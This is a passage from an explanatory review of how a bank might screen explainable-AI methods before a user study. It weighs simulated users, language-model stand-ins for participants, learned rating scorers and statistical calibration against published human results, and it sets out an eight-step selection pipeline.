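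That limit can change the answer. One screen in the later user study showed an imaginary alien's measurements as 90, 40, 20 and 100, with attributions of −0.13, −1, 0.6 and 0.5. The full sum is −11.7 − 40 + 12 + 50 = 10.3, which suggests the alien is healthy. The two largest attributions by absolute value give −40 + 12 = −28, which suggests it is sick.

The simulated user did three tasks, and different properties won:

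- In the forbidden-feature task, it judged whether the AI had used a feature that it was not allowed to use. A bank's compliance officer might do the same for gender. Faithful explanations won, because they included even small influences.
- In counterfactual simulation, it judged whether the AI's output would rise or fall after a change to one feature. Robust explanations won, because they captured the overall trend and left out local ups and downs.
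- In forward simulation, faithful and sparse explanations tied when attention was unlimited. Sparse ones won when it was limited.

Nofshin and colleagues then gave the tasks to people, presented as medical decisions about aliens so that prior knowledge wouldn't help. They ran forward simulation with and without time pressure, which stood in for limited attention. Of 287 people recruited, 156 passed the comprehension checks. The simulated user had predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanation types. Seven held among all participants, and 13 held among the better-scoring half of each group. Among all participants, all three predictions for the forbidden-feature task held, but none of the five for forward simulation under time pressure did.

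The evidence supports a more modest claim than that of Nofshin and colleagues, who call this a successful validation and say that XAIsim2real accurately predicts what helps users. The groups had a median of ten participants. At the study's significance level, a comparison of two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.4 standard deviations or more. The ten failed predictions are therefore mostly inconclusive. The small groups also weaken the finding that no prediction came out backwards, especially since the tests were one-sided, and a one-sided test in the predicted direction can't register a significant reversal.

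The choice of conditions and test items also favoured the predictions. The simulation covered 18 combinations of task, formula and type of user, and Nofshin and colleagues chose four with clear differences for the human study. Of the 30 test items for each task, the simulated user had answered ten correctly with the winning explanation and ten incorrectly. Including the ten incorrect ones gives some protection against a rigged result. Still, the study tested strong predictions on selected items, and a bank's ordinary applications would probably show smaller differences. The study also did not follow up the combinations in which the simulation found no difference, so it gives little evidence of how often a simulated user would miss an explanation that helps people.

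The figure of 13 out of 17 is the least reliable, because the participants' own test scores determined who was in the better half. Dropping the low scorers makes each group look more uniform, so a gap between two groups seems more certain than it is. If two groups of ten came from the same normal distribution, comparing their top halves in the usual way would understate the standard error by about a quarter. The bank also couldn't use such a result directly, because it can't send letters only to the applicants who will understand them.

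The subgroup suggests why the predictions fell short. Participants' scores tended to cluster near perfect or near guessing, as in Baer and colleagues' experiment with shifted heat maps. Their descriptions of their strategies fit this pattern. Some had worked out the weighted sum, while others had invented rules from the ten examples or admitted they had no strategy. The simulated user may reasonably predict how well people can do once they have found a good strategy, but it doesn't predict how many will find one.

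A prediction can also be correct for the wrong reason. Robust explanations did best on the counterfactual task, but several participants who saw them had stopped using them. Nofshin and colleagues think these explanations were easy to ignore because they never changed, which left participants free to work out the pattern from the examples.

### Models based on how people reason

A depth limit and a cap on attention are guesses about human reasoning. Two papers from 2026 instead build simulated users from strategies that people used. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's output from five features. All the students who saw signed attributions compared the total for each side, usually starting with the longest bars. Students who saw unsigned importance scores used several strategies, including the mistaken one of looking for patterns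 in the scores while ignoring the feature values.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues turned each strategy into a program with an imperfect memory. Most of the programs judge a new case by its similarity to remembered ones, and older memories count for less. The weight of a remembered case is

e^(−αd) / √t,

where d is its distance from the new case, t is the time since the program saw it, and α sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A case four times as old counts half as much, and the program forgets cases that have faded too far.

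They then fitted the programs to the answers of 335 online participants. With signed attributions, the best-fitting programs gave people's actual answers a typical probability of 73%, compared with 65% for a neural network, the best of three standard machine-learning models. However, the programs have more adjustable parameters, and on a measure that penalises this, the neural network fitted better for signed attributions. The programs still fitted slightly better in the other conditions.

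The programs' accuracy across conditions had a correlation of 0.99 with human accuracy. This can't be compared fairly with the much lower correlations for metrics, because Bin Rawshan and colleagues had fitted the programs to the same participants, including the share who used each strategy. The correlation shows that the programs can reproduce known results, but not that they can predict results for an untested method. The researchers also used the programs to make predictions for new situations, for example that plain gradients would help people less than SHAP. They offer these predictions as hypotheses and say that firm conclusions still need real user studies.

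The same team had already compared two forms of explanation that the bank might consider. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) showed 340 participants a model's workings as a list of weights, a decision tree or both. Weights helped most with predictions about wine quality, and the tree helped most with mushrooms, where the model's pattern was less linear. People also found the tree much harder to use from memory than when it was in front of them. The best form of explanation could therefore be different for a bank that trains loan officers on explanations and then takes them away than for one that shows an explanation with every application.

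Their simulated user chooses among seven strategies by weighing the chance of a correct answer against the time it takes. For a list of weights, it measures how clear the evidence is by

|sum of contributions| / sum of |contributions|.

Contributions of +4 and −1 give 3/5, or 0.60. Contributions of +10 and −7 have the same total but give only 3/17, or 0.18, so the simulated user answers more slowly and makes more mistakes. A network that had learned to add up contributions would perform equally well on both. The simulated user fitted people's answers better than four simpler models, even after the penalty for extra parameters.

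Models like these can show why people fail with an explanation, which an ordinary agent can't. In the *CoAX* study, for example, between 22% and 35% of the sessions with unsigned scores best fitted a strategy of ignoring the explanation. But the bank would first need to interview loan officers about their strategies and collect enough of their answers to fit the model. That is itself a user study, so it makes sense only if the bank expects to reuse the model for many comparisons. Both papers also drew on students and online participants, who may not reason about a loan application as a loan officer would.

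### Rejecting methods and ranking the survivors

Training an agent on the study task tests whether the screen, including the explanation, contains enough information to answer the question, and whether a program can learn to extract it. The information on the screen sets a limit on accuracy that neither the agent nor a participant without outside knowledge can exceed, except by luck. If a capable agent with plenty of examples stays close to guessing, the limit is probably low, and people will fail too. If the agent gets everything right, the limit is 100%, but people could still score anything below that. In the comparisons by Chen and colleagues, agents scored about 100% in four arms where people scored between 64% and 82%.

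One of the film reviews used by Hase and Bansal shows how an explanation can lack the information students need. The model had classed "A bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchors gave "bittersweet" as the only condition for that result. The edited review replaced the word with "teary". Because the explanation covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", students couldn't use it to predict the model's output for the edited review, however carefully they read it.

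The bank could test its letters in the same way. In the example from Shanklin and colleagues, the letter left out a factor that would have been more effective to correct than either of the two it listed. The bank could train an agent on many such letters to predict the most effective correction. If the agent did no better than guessing, the letters would need to give different reasons, because rewording the existing ones wouldn't help applicants choose what to correct.

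Agents are much less useful for ranking the methods that pass, because they don't capture most of what makes an explanation easy or hard for people to use. If software reversed the sign of every attribution, an agent could learn the reversed code and score as well as before, but people would be badly misled. For the same reason, an agent can't detect an unfaithful explanation that happens to reveal the answer, so Chen and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness separately. An agent that receives only numbers also can't compare layouts, so if the bank's 108 versions of LIME include three layouts, the agent can distinguish at most 36 of them.

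People can also have too much to read, or misread what they see. In pilot studies for the furniture task, participants struggled with three or more measurements, so Chen and colleagues cut the number to two. Many participants in one pilot thought a positive score for length meant that a longer item would cost more, which is wrong for SHAP. The researchers then shortened the instructions, which the agent never received, to encourage people to learn from feedback.

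The direct evidence on rejections is encouraging but limited. In the two studies Chen and colleagues ran themselves, the agents did poorly with SHAP and GAM on the counterfactual question and with LIME on the data bug. People did no better than guessing in any of these three cases, so all three rejections would have been right. But a screen whose rejections were right only 37% of the time would still be right all three times about one time in twenty.

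A rejection is wrong when people can use the information on the screen but the agent can't. This can happen because people have knowledge that the agent lacks. In the forbidden-feature task, people did better than the decision tree because many of them realised that any attribution other than zero meant the AI had used the feature. The tree learned too high a cut-off from its ten examples. Chen and colleagues note that people still learn better than machines from many kinds of data. An agent that has never seen a wolf, for instance, might not notice that a saliency map highlights the snow behind one.

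Signed attributions are the most worrying example for the bank, since most of its candidates produce them. In the *CoAX* study, the standard machine-learning models had ten training examples each. With signed attributions, all of them were less accurate than people, perhaps because ten examples were too few for them to learn to add up the bars. Without explanations, the neural network and a model that copies the most similar examples were more accurate than people. For these two models, subtracting the score without explanations from the score with them would therefore underestimate how much the explanations help people, because the first score is too high and the second is too low. An agent that is already nearly perfect without explanations would also underestimate the benefit, because its score has almost no room to improve, even if people would find the task impossible without help.

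The bank can guard against wrong rejections by giving the agent more examples until its accuracy stops rising, and by trying a second kind of agent. On the furniture question, the neural network scored 94.5% with LIME after 16 examples. Chen and colleagues also tried a model made of decision trees, which scored 48% after 16 examples and 99.6% after 64. A bank that used only the decision-tree model and stopped at 16 examples, about as many practice questions as the participants had, would have rejected LIME, the only method that helped the participants.

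The bank should also give the agent an explanation that is known to contain the answer, in the same format as the real ones. If the agent fails even with that explanation, the low scores of the explanation methods are not a reason to drop them.

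## Language models and learned scorers in place of participants

A large language model can read the instructions, the case and the explanation as a participant would. The bank could therefore use one to compare the clarity of two wordings of a denial letter, which a small program trained on rows of numbers can't do. Many models also accept images, so the bank could give one a screenshot of what the loan officer sees. The model needs no practice data, and thousands of simulated sessions can cost about as much as one participant.

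Researchers use language models and learned scorers in place of participants in three ways. A language model can do the study task, such as predicting what a classifier will output. It can also rate explanations for clarity or trustworthiness. A scorer trained on people's past ratings can predict how they would rate a new explanation. Only the first approach measures task performance. The other two predict people's opinions, which can improve even when an explanation doesn't help them.

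### A language model that does the task

In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had language models do forward simulation for text classifiers with concept-based explanations. Software extracted concepts from a classifier's internal representation of texts and described each one, for example by listing the five words that activated it most.

Each experiment has up to three phases. First, the language model receives a description of the task and a list of the concepts that matter for each class. Next, it receives some texts with the classifier's outputs, and sometimes the concepts behind each output. Finally, it predicts the outputs for new texts without explanations, and its accuracy is the explanation method's score. Running GPT-4o-mini on 24,560 settings, covering four datasets and five classifiers, cost about $7.

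Because some datasets are harder than others, scores from different settings aren't comparable. Poché and colleagues therefore treat each setting as a ballot. If one method beats another in 70 settings, ties in 10 and loses in 20, it gets (2 × 70 + 10) / 200, or 75% of the points. A share of 50% or more counts as a pairwise win, and the method with the most pairwise wins ranks first. The ranking ignores margins, so a method that wins narrowly in most settings can outrank one that wins less often but by much more.

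Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which describes each text as a sum of concepts, none in a negative amount, ranked first overall. Two other standard techniques, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, ranked below no explanation. On one set of film reviews, only NMF did better than no explanation.

Explanations made no detectable difference when the prompt used real class names, such as "surgeon", probably because GPT-4o-mini could classify the texts itself and ignored the concepts. Explanations clearly helped once the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0". But real users would see the real names, so the language model benefited from explanations only on a task that users don't do.

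Two versions of Gemini 1.5 produced nearly the same ranking as GPT-4o-mini, again with NMF first. This agreement is weak evidence about people, since language models trained on similar text may share the same errors. Poché and colleagues acknowledge they have no proof that people would produce this ranking. They rely on an earlier experiment by De Bona and colleagues, in which language models' results correlated highly with human ones. Kenny and colleagues describe that experiment as the first of its kind for explanations, but it reproduced only one user study, with a two-by-two design, and tested whether the same effects appeared rather than whether several methods ranked in the same order.

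### A language model that rates explanations

In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 38 people with two language models, GPT-4o and a small Mistral model. Each person and model saw an iris flower's four measurements and the average measurements of two species. They also saw LIME's output, similar flowers from the training data, or no explanation. They then named the species and rated five statements from 1 to 5, such as "I trust this explanation to guide my decision-making process." The researchers ran each language model 38 times to match the number of people.

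People and both models rated LIME and similar-case explanations above no explanation. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models can assess explanations through ratings, though not well enough to replace people. Even this conclusion may be too generous, since noticing that an explanation is missing takes little judgement. A bank would care more about how the two explanations compare with each other. People's ratings of the two did not differ significantly on any of the five statements, while GPT-4o's differed on all five.

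The F statistics help explain the difference. F divides the variation between conditions by the variation within them. It was between 21 and 30 for people's ratings and above 5,000 for GPT-4o's. The model gave almost the same ratings on every run, so even small differences between explanations became significant. Ratings from 38 runs of one model are more like repeated ratings from one person than ratings from 38 people.

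Explanations significantly affected people's accuracy in naming the species, but not GPT-4o's. The F statistic for GPT-4o's accuracy was 1.00, exactly the value that would result if 113 of its 114 scores were identical. GPT-4o probably just compared each flower with the species averages, although its instructions were to use only the explanation.

### A scorer trained on people's ratings

In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) built a scorer called PASTA. They explained the outputs of seven image classifiers with 20 methods, 14 that produce saliency maps and six that list concepts. Twenty-four people in India, aged 19 to 37, rated the explanations on six questions, including whether an explanation matched how they would explain the class themselves, whether they could trust it, and whether it was easy to understand. Each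 of the 21,100 explanations received five ratings per question, for a total of 633,000.

To score an explanation, PASTA lays the saliency map over the image or turns the list of concepts into a sentence. A pretrained model converts the result into a list of numbers. A small network uses these numbers and the class label to predict the most common of the five ratings.

Kazmierczak and colleagues tested PASTA on images and methods that were not in its training data. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On whether the explanation matched the rater's own, the best version of PASTA scored 0.47, while a typical rater's agreement with the most common rating was 0.85. On ease of understanding, the figures were 0.24 and 0.73. The human figures are somewhat inflated, because each rater's own answer helps to determine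 the most common one. But the same 24 people supplied the ratings for both training and testing, so PASTA might do worse at predicting the ratings of other people, such as US loan applicants.

These figures describe agreement on single explanations. To check whole methods, Kazmierczak and colleagues compared PASTA's ranking of three saliency methods with that of an existing benchmark, which itself uses a program that imitates human judgements. Both rank guided backpropagation last, and the researchers call the two rankings consistent. However, PASTA scores Grad-CAM slightly above RISE (3.15 to 3.11), while the benchmark puts RISE well ahead.

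Preference for an explanation doesn't show whether it is true. PASTA receives the picture and the label but has no access to the classifier, so it can't detect a convincing map that misrepresents how the classifier works. The researchers showed the risk by adding PASTA's score to RISE, which builds a saliency map by hiding random parts of an image. When they optimised only for PASTA's score, the maps highlighted spurious areas and left out other areas. They warn that such maps neglect the classifier's behaviour.

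In another test, they picked the highest-scoring explanation for each image and concluded that this did not compromise faithfulness. The faithfulness correlation was 0.063 for the chosen explanations and 0.058 for the average method. Both are close to zero, so faithfulness was low to begin with and could not have fallen much.

### Fourteen models and five human studies

Kenny and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether language models rank explanations as people do. They adapted five published human studies for 14 models, from small open ones such as Gemma 3 27B to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus. Most prompts told the model to pretend to be a participant or user. For every study except the one on recourse, which works differently, the researchers averaged each model's results for each type of explanation and compared the resulting order with the published human order. They measured agreement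 with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The table gives the mean correlation across the 14 models.

| Study | What people did | Human result | Main change for the models | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Rated how likely they were to see a recommended film | Similar users' ratings persuaded best | Used 6 of 21 explanations | 0.76 |
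| Teaching | Learned to make predictions about blood alcohol | Counterfactual, then causal, then none | Invented data with unnamed features | 0.71 |
| Reliance | Predicted incomes with an AI's advice | Similar cases, then none, then saliency | Removed the AI's advice from the control arm | 0.67 |
| Model improvement | Edited the training data of a diabetes model | Combined dashboard, then data, then model | Counted the best of five attempts | 0.57 |
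| Recourse | Rated their willingness to follow plans for getting a loan | Less willing when plans required bigger changes | Used a different credit dataset | 0.51 |

The overall mean was 0.65, and individual models ranged from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 and Claude 4.8 Opus 0.61, so the most capable models were not clearly the best stand-ins for participants, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

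The figure of 0.65 is close to the value for the strong proxy in the ten-candidate model, and far above most correlations between standard metrics and human results. But Kenny and colleagues did not score the same explanations with automated metrics, so their experiments can't show that a language model is a better proxy than those metrics. There are also several reasons to think that 0.65 overstates the agreement with people.

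### How strong the agreement is

The teaching, reliance and model improvement studies each have only three conditions, so a random ranking would have a correlation of 0.5 or more with the human ranking half the time. Of the six possible orders, one matches the human ranking, two swap a pair of neighbours and have a correlation of 0.5, two have a correlation of −0.5, and the full reversal has a correlation of −1.

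Of the 42 results in these studies, 39 were at least 0.5, compared with 21 expected by chance. The 14 models learned from similar text and saw nearly the same materials, so this is weaker evidence than 42 independent results, which would be overwhelming. If the models all effectively gave the same answer in each study, there would be only three separate results, and all three would be at least 0.5 by chance one time in eight.

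A correlation of 0.5 is more useful for drawing up a shortlist than for choosing a single method. With three conditions, the best one must be in the top two, but it comes first in only one of the two orders that give 0.5.

Kenny and colleagues' uncertainty ranges cover only the variation in the language models' answers and treat the human ranking as exact. In the teaching study, people averaged 63.6% with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% with neither. These gaps are just over 2 points, so the order could easily change if someone repeated the study, yet GPT-5's range for it is 1.00 to 1.00. Kenny and colleagues note that the human order doesn't imply that every difference was significant. For model improvement, the human order comes from a published chart.

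The recourse result does not compare explanation methods. The researchers generated 200 plans for 39 rejected applicants and asked each language model how willing it would be to follow them. They correlated willingness with the total size of the changes each plan required, and counted it as agreement if plans with larger changes got lower ratings. The proximity metric, which simulated users are supposed to improve on, rates plans by the size of the changes alone, so it would score a perfect 1.00 on this test. In the original study, size correlated only moderately with people's willingness, so a model that scores 0.76 may be following size more closely than people do.

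Two further choices probably raised the average. Kenny and colleagues dropped, after the fact, a version of the recourse analysis that counted how many features a plan changed. They also moved a second reliance task, on text classification, to an appendix. They explain both decisions and publish the results, but the main figure of 0.65 excludes both that analysis and that task. In the remaining reliance task, the control arm had no AI advice, so a gain over the control could come from the advice rather than the explanation.

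Model improvement was the least consistent of the ranking tests. In the original study, 70 healthcare professionals tried to improve a diabetes classifier by changing its training data, and they did best with a dashboard that described both the data and the model. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus both scored −0.5 on this study. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored a perfect 1.00, but that score is unreliable because its uncertainty range runs from −1.00 to 1.00.

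To find out why, the researchers had a language model review 420 of the models' fourth attempts. Only 40 beat the best earlier result, and 19 of those did so by classifying just one more of the 116 patients correctly. About a fifth of the responses contradicted the numbers in the prompt, but these succeeded almost as often as the rest. The test may have been too coarse to distinguish the dashboards, which overlapped in content and also produced similar results with people.

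Kenny and colleagues suggest 100 samples as a starting point, because at that size 93.4% of pairwise comparisons had the same direction as in the full data. But the full data came from the same language model, so this figure measures the model's agreement with itself, and a model that always ranked the worst explanation first would also score high. The researchers also report 96.7% at 300 samples, but some studies had far fewer than 300 samples available. In the engagement study, each model had produced only 77 sets of ratings, and drawing 300 from 77 with replacement makes a ranking look more stable without adding information.

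The engagement study is the best evidence of agreement because it ranks six conditions. A random order of six would reach a correlation of about 0.77 about one time in 20. But some of the agreement may come from recognising one bad explanation. People's average ratings for five of the conditions, including the one with no explanation, were between 4.93 and 5.25 on a seven-point scale, while the sixth averaged 3.94.

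Large differences were also easier to reproduce in general. Across 26 pairs of conditions from four of the studies, the size of the gap in human results correlated at 0.54 with the share of language models that got the order right. This is expected because a proxy's errors are less likely to reverse a large gap. The bank might therefore use a language model to compare LIME with counterfactuals, but it shouldn't expect useful distinctions among 108 versions of LIME.

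### When the model doesn't need the explanation

In the text task that Kenny and colleagues moved to the appendix, the models identified people's professions from short biographies. They did this so well unaided that the explanations could help little. The AI advising them was right only about 62.5% of the time, so its advice could even have lowered their accuracy.

If a language model already predicts most decisions correctly on its own, explanations can raise its accuracy only slightly, which makes explanation methods harder to compare. Suppose loan officers predict 60% of the bank model's decisions correctly on their own, 65% with one explanation method and 75% with another. A strong language model might score 95%, 95.5% and 96% in the same conditions. The methods rank in the same order, but a study needs about 330 independent answers per method for an 80% chance of detecting the officers'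 10-point gap, and about 26,000 for the same chance of detecting the language model's half-point gap. If the language model scored 100% in every condition, no number of answers would reveal a difference between the methods.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared how much explanations help people with how much they help language models. GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge and explained its answers. Then 28 volunteers predicted its answers to follow-up questions, first without the explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

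Two language models of different strength did a similar task with explanations from GPT-4 and two other models. The explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15. Hong and Roth attribute the smaller gain to the stronger model's better predictions without explanations. On follow-up questions that included extra background facts, for example, it was right 62.7% of the time before seeing any explanation, compared with 40.5% for the weaker model. People improved most on these questions, by 6 points, but the stronger model had little room to improve.

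Both models gained far more than the 2 points that people gained. The language model's predictions matched people's on about 60% of the questions that people answered, compared with 50% for random guessing. Simulating the study would have made the explanations look very useful, although they barely helped people. The weaker model's gain was even further from the human result than the stronger model's, so switching to a less capable model would restore the room for improvement without making the simulation more realistic.

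As language models improve, they will do more study tasks almost perfectly without explanations, and those tasks will stop distinguishing between explanations. Forward simulation is less affected, because the right answer doesn't reveal a classifier's mistakes. But most classifiers are usually right, so a language model that can work out the right answer can predict most of their outputs. The bank could test applications on which its credit model made surprising decisions, or hide the class names as Poché and colleagues did. Either change would make the outputs harder to predict without an explanation, but would also make the task less like a loan officer's normal work. Ratings of willingness or preference have no right answer, so this problem doesn't affect them.

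### Memorised data and changed prompts

A language model may already have seen the data in a human study, or even its results. Kenny and colleagues therefore replaced the blood alcohol data in the teaching study, because the formula behind it is widely published. They also asked GPT-4o to recall the average ratings from the film study, and its answers had a correlation of only 0.21 with the real ones. This is reassuring, but they tested only one model with one prompt, and results that a model can't recite may still influence its answers.

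Kenny and colleagues argue that memorised labels would raise accuracy equally in every condition and so preserve the ranking, as long as the model still had room to improve. A bank that relies on published tests of agreement between models and people faces a different problem. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (*This human study did not involve human subjects*, 2026) point out that agreement on familiar studies may not carry over to new ones. They cite a review of 53 studies that compared people with language models, and only one of the studies used new scenarios. The bank's applications and explanations would be new to the model, so the agreement could be lower than published figures suggest.

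Small changes in wording seem to matter little. Kenny and colleagues replaced one to five words with synonyms in each of 150 teaching prompts and gave the original and edited versions to GPT-5 mini, eight times each. The most common answer stayed the same for 148 of the 150. But they tested only one model and did not vary the description of the participant or the presentation of the explanation. They recommend averaging over several versions of the prompt.

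A study from outside explanation research shows how simulated participants can mislead researchers comparing algorithms. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, had participants edit summaries to suit readers such as children or managers. The study compared two algorithms for learning each participant's preferences. With GPT-4o as the participant, both algorithms beat a version without personalisation after one summary, then stopped improving. With 30 people, only one algorithm improved over time. Gröner and Chiou doubt even that result, because the people in that algorithm's group mostly just deleted sentences.

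GPT-4o also wrote the summaries, and its default style was close to the style it treated as suitable for chief executives. If the bank uses a language model to word its denial letters, the same model may be biased in favour of those letters when used as a judge.

### Correcting simulated answers with human ones

Most of this work treats the language model as a participant. Researchers check that it reproduces some known human results, then accept its other answers without checking them. Hullman and colleagues explain that good average accuracy is not enough, because the model's errors must also be unrelated to whatever the study compares, such as the explanation methods. In one simulation they cite, labels that were 90% accurate produced an estimate off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

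Language models also tend to produce differences that people don't show. Hullman and colleagues describe a replication of 156 experiments from psychology and management in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Such models would probably let many useless explanation methods onto a shortlist. They also did worse on socially sensitive topics, such as race and gender, which matters to a bank whose applicants come from many groups. The share of reproduced effects fell from 77% to 42% on those topics.

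Statistical calibration instead uses human answers to correct the simulated ones. One version, prediction-powered inference, estimates the human average as

human mean − λ × (simulated mean for the same people − simulated mean for other people).

Suppose the bank tests methods A and B on 50 loan officers each and records the percentage of model decisions they predict correctly. It also has a language model simulate those officers, using their backgrounds and the applications they saw, and simulate another 2,000 officers for each method.

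| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real officers | 62 | 66 |
| The same 50, simulated | 75 | 70 |
| 2,000 others, simulated | 71 | 69 |
| Corrected estimate, λ = 1 | 58 | 65 |

The 2,000 simulated officers scored 71 with A and 69 with B, but the simulation overestimated the real officers by 13 points with A and by only 4 with B. Subtracting these errors gives 58 for A and 65 for B. The formula gives the same results, for example 62 − (75 − 71) = 58 for A. It lowers A's human average because the simulated scores suggest that A's 50 officers had easier applications than usual.

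The value of λ sets how much weight the simulated answers get, and software chooses it to make the estimate as precise as possible. At λ = 0.5, the estimates would be 60 and 65.5. If the simulated answers contain no information about the real ones, the best λ is 0, and the estimate is the human average.

The language model doesn't have to be accurate or unbiased for this to work. But the real and simulated officers must come from the same population, or the bank must know how to reweight them. The model must not have learned from the officers' answers, and both samples must be reasonably large. With very few people, the estimated error is unreliable. Hullman and colleagues point out that once the bank has enough people to estimate the error well, it may not need the simulated answers.

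So far, the gains have been small. In a study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions. With a very large number of simulated answers,

effective number of people = actual number / (1 − c²),

where c is the correlation between real and simulated scores across the people in one arm. The result for moral dilemmas corresponds to a c of about 0.35. At that level, 50 loan officers would be worth about 57. If c were 0.7, they would be worth about 98.

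Calibration also needs human answers for every method it compares, because the simulation's error can differ between methods, as it did for A and B. It can make the final user study more precise, but it can't correct the scores of methods that no one has tested on people. For those, the bank would have to assume that the simulation's errors are similar across methods. Hullman and colleagues consider uncorrected simulations useful for deciding what to test on people, but warn that the rankings are coarser than they look. They suggest that researchers publish the simulated screening results with the human results that followed, so that others can measure how coarse the rankings are.

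## Building the pipeline from candidates to user study

A bank that wants to go from a long list of candidates to a user study can start with the three-step workflow in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023), which comes from their group at Carnegie Mellon University. Researchers first define a concrete use case, often with experts in the field. They then select methods to compare, including alternatives that aren't explanations. Finally, they test the methods against those alternatives, starting with noisy evaluations that need few resources to narrow the list and ending with real users.

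The group has tried the workflow in two settings. At the fraud-detection company Feedzai, they had real analysts and real transactions, so they went straight to a user study. LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter all failed to improve the analysts' decisions compared with showing the model's score alone. The other project used a simplified version of matching conference papers with suitable reviewers. Most participants who saw highlights from standard explanation methods thought the highlights helped, but they made worse decisions. A tool built for the task, which highlighted similar passages in the paper and the reviewer's profile, beat both the standard methods and no explanation. That tool doesn't explain the model, so a shortlist of explanation methods would have left it out.

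The workflow says little about how to narrow the field or how many people to recruit. The table divides the work into eight steps.

| Step | Main choice | Sign that it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the task and the human result | Who should get better at what | The team can't say which result would count as a failure |
| 2. List candidates with their settings | How widely to search | Every candidate comes from one software package |
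| 3. Reject on minimum checks | Which properties a method must have | Random explanations pass, or correct ones fail |
| 4. Screen with a simulated user | Which agent, with how much training | The agent does equally well with shuffled explanations |
| 5. Pick survivors | How many, and of which kinds | Two survivors give most applicants the same reasons |
| 6. Pilot | What to change before the study | The control group is nearly perfect, or everyone is guessing |
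| 7. Run the study | People per arm, and when to stop an arm | The study could miss a gain the bank cares about |
| 8. Feed the results back | Whether to keep the screen | A method that the screen ranked low beats the survivors |

### Fix the task and the human result

The human result has to come first because changing the task can change which explanation looks best. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared two kinds of explanation on two tasks. A simulated AI judged, with 75% accuracy, whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on a plate of food. It explained its answers with either pictures of similar plates or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. In the other, 102 people made the decision themselves, most of them with the AI's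 recommendation and explanations.

When people predicted the AI's answers, 62% preferred the similar plates, and accuracy was 64% with either explanation. When they made the decisions, 63% preferred the ingredient lists, and overall accuracy again did not differ significantly. But when the AI was wrong, people were right 63% of the time with similar plates and only 48% of the time with ingredient lists.

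Neither experiment found a difference in overall accuracy, so the prediction task was not misleading on that point. But it did not reveal that one explanation made the AI's mistakes easier to catch. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting an AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can ignore it. They repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

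Satisfaction is an even worse choice of main result. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught 189 people to choose the best age for claiming US retirement benefits. After each of ten practice cases, one group saw a useful explanation, for example that a person with a long lifespan should wait for larger monthly payments. A second group saw a placebic explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no information. It might say that claiming at 70 brings this person the most benefits, which the on-screen answer had already shown. A third group saw no explanation.

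In a test without help, people who had seen useful explanations were off by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for those who had seen placebic (empty) explanations and 2.87 for those who had seen none. The two groups that saw explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, so a bank that chose explanations by satisfaction could have picked the placebic ones.

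The evidence for an advantage over no explanation is weaker. The difference was significant for participants' bonus pay, which fell with each year of error, but not for the error itself (p = 0.073). People given placebic explanations were also not significantly more satisfied with the practice session than people given none, so the experiment did not support the prediction in the same team's *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) that most explanations raise satisfaction whatever their quality.

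Trust can be just as misleading in credit decisions. *OpenHEXAI* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2024) presents open-source software for running user studies and a benchmark study that used it. On a German credit dataset, participants trusted the model's predictions least when these were explained with integrated gradients, but their decisions were 73.7% accurate. With SmoothGrad, they trusted the predictions more and were only 55.2% accurate.

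The bank should therefore choose one main result that measures performance. For the denial letters, it could be the share of readers who pick the correction that would lower the applicant's risk score most. For loan officers, it could be the share of past loans they judge correctly, in a sample that includes enough of the model's mistakes to measure their reliance on it. The bank should also decide the smallest gain worth having, because the number of participants depends on it.

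### List the candidates and remove the unsound ones

Convenience tends to influence which methods become candidates. Of the practitioners Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 47% had chosen a method because it was popular, and only 29% because it had rigorous research behind it. For the letters, the bank could add simple options that need no explanation software, such as a table comparing the applicant with a typical approved applicant.

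Each entry should specify the settings and the layout as well as the method. The bank can then run all the versions on a few hundred past applications, group those that nearly always produce the same reasons, and keep one from each group. This may reduce the 108 versions of LIME to a handful before scoring begins.

The minimum checks should cover only properties that a method needs regardless of how it performs in a user study. A method should fail if its reasons stay the same when the bank randomises the model, if they are no more faithful than random ones, or if they take too long to compute. The bank can test each check by confirming that random explanations fail it and that explanations of a simple artificial model with a known formula pass. The checks should leave out sparsity and similar preferences, because each extra requirement can remove a good method.

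### Screen the rest, then choose different kinds

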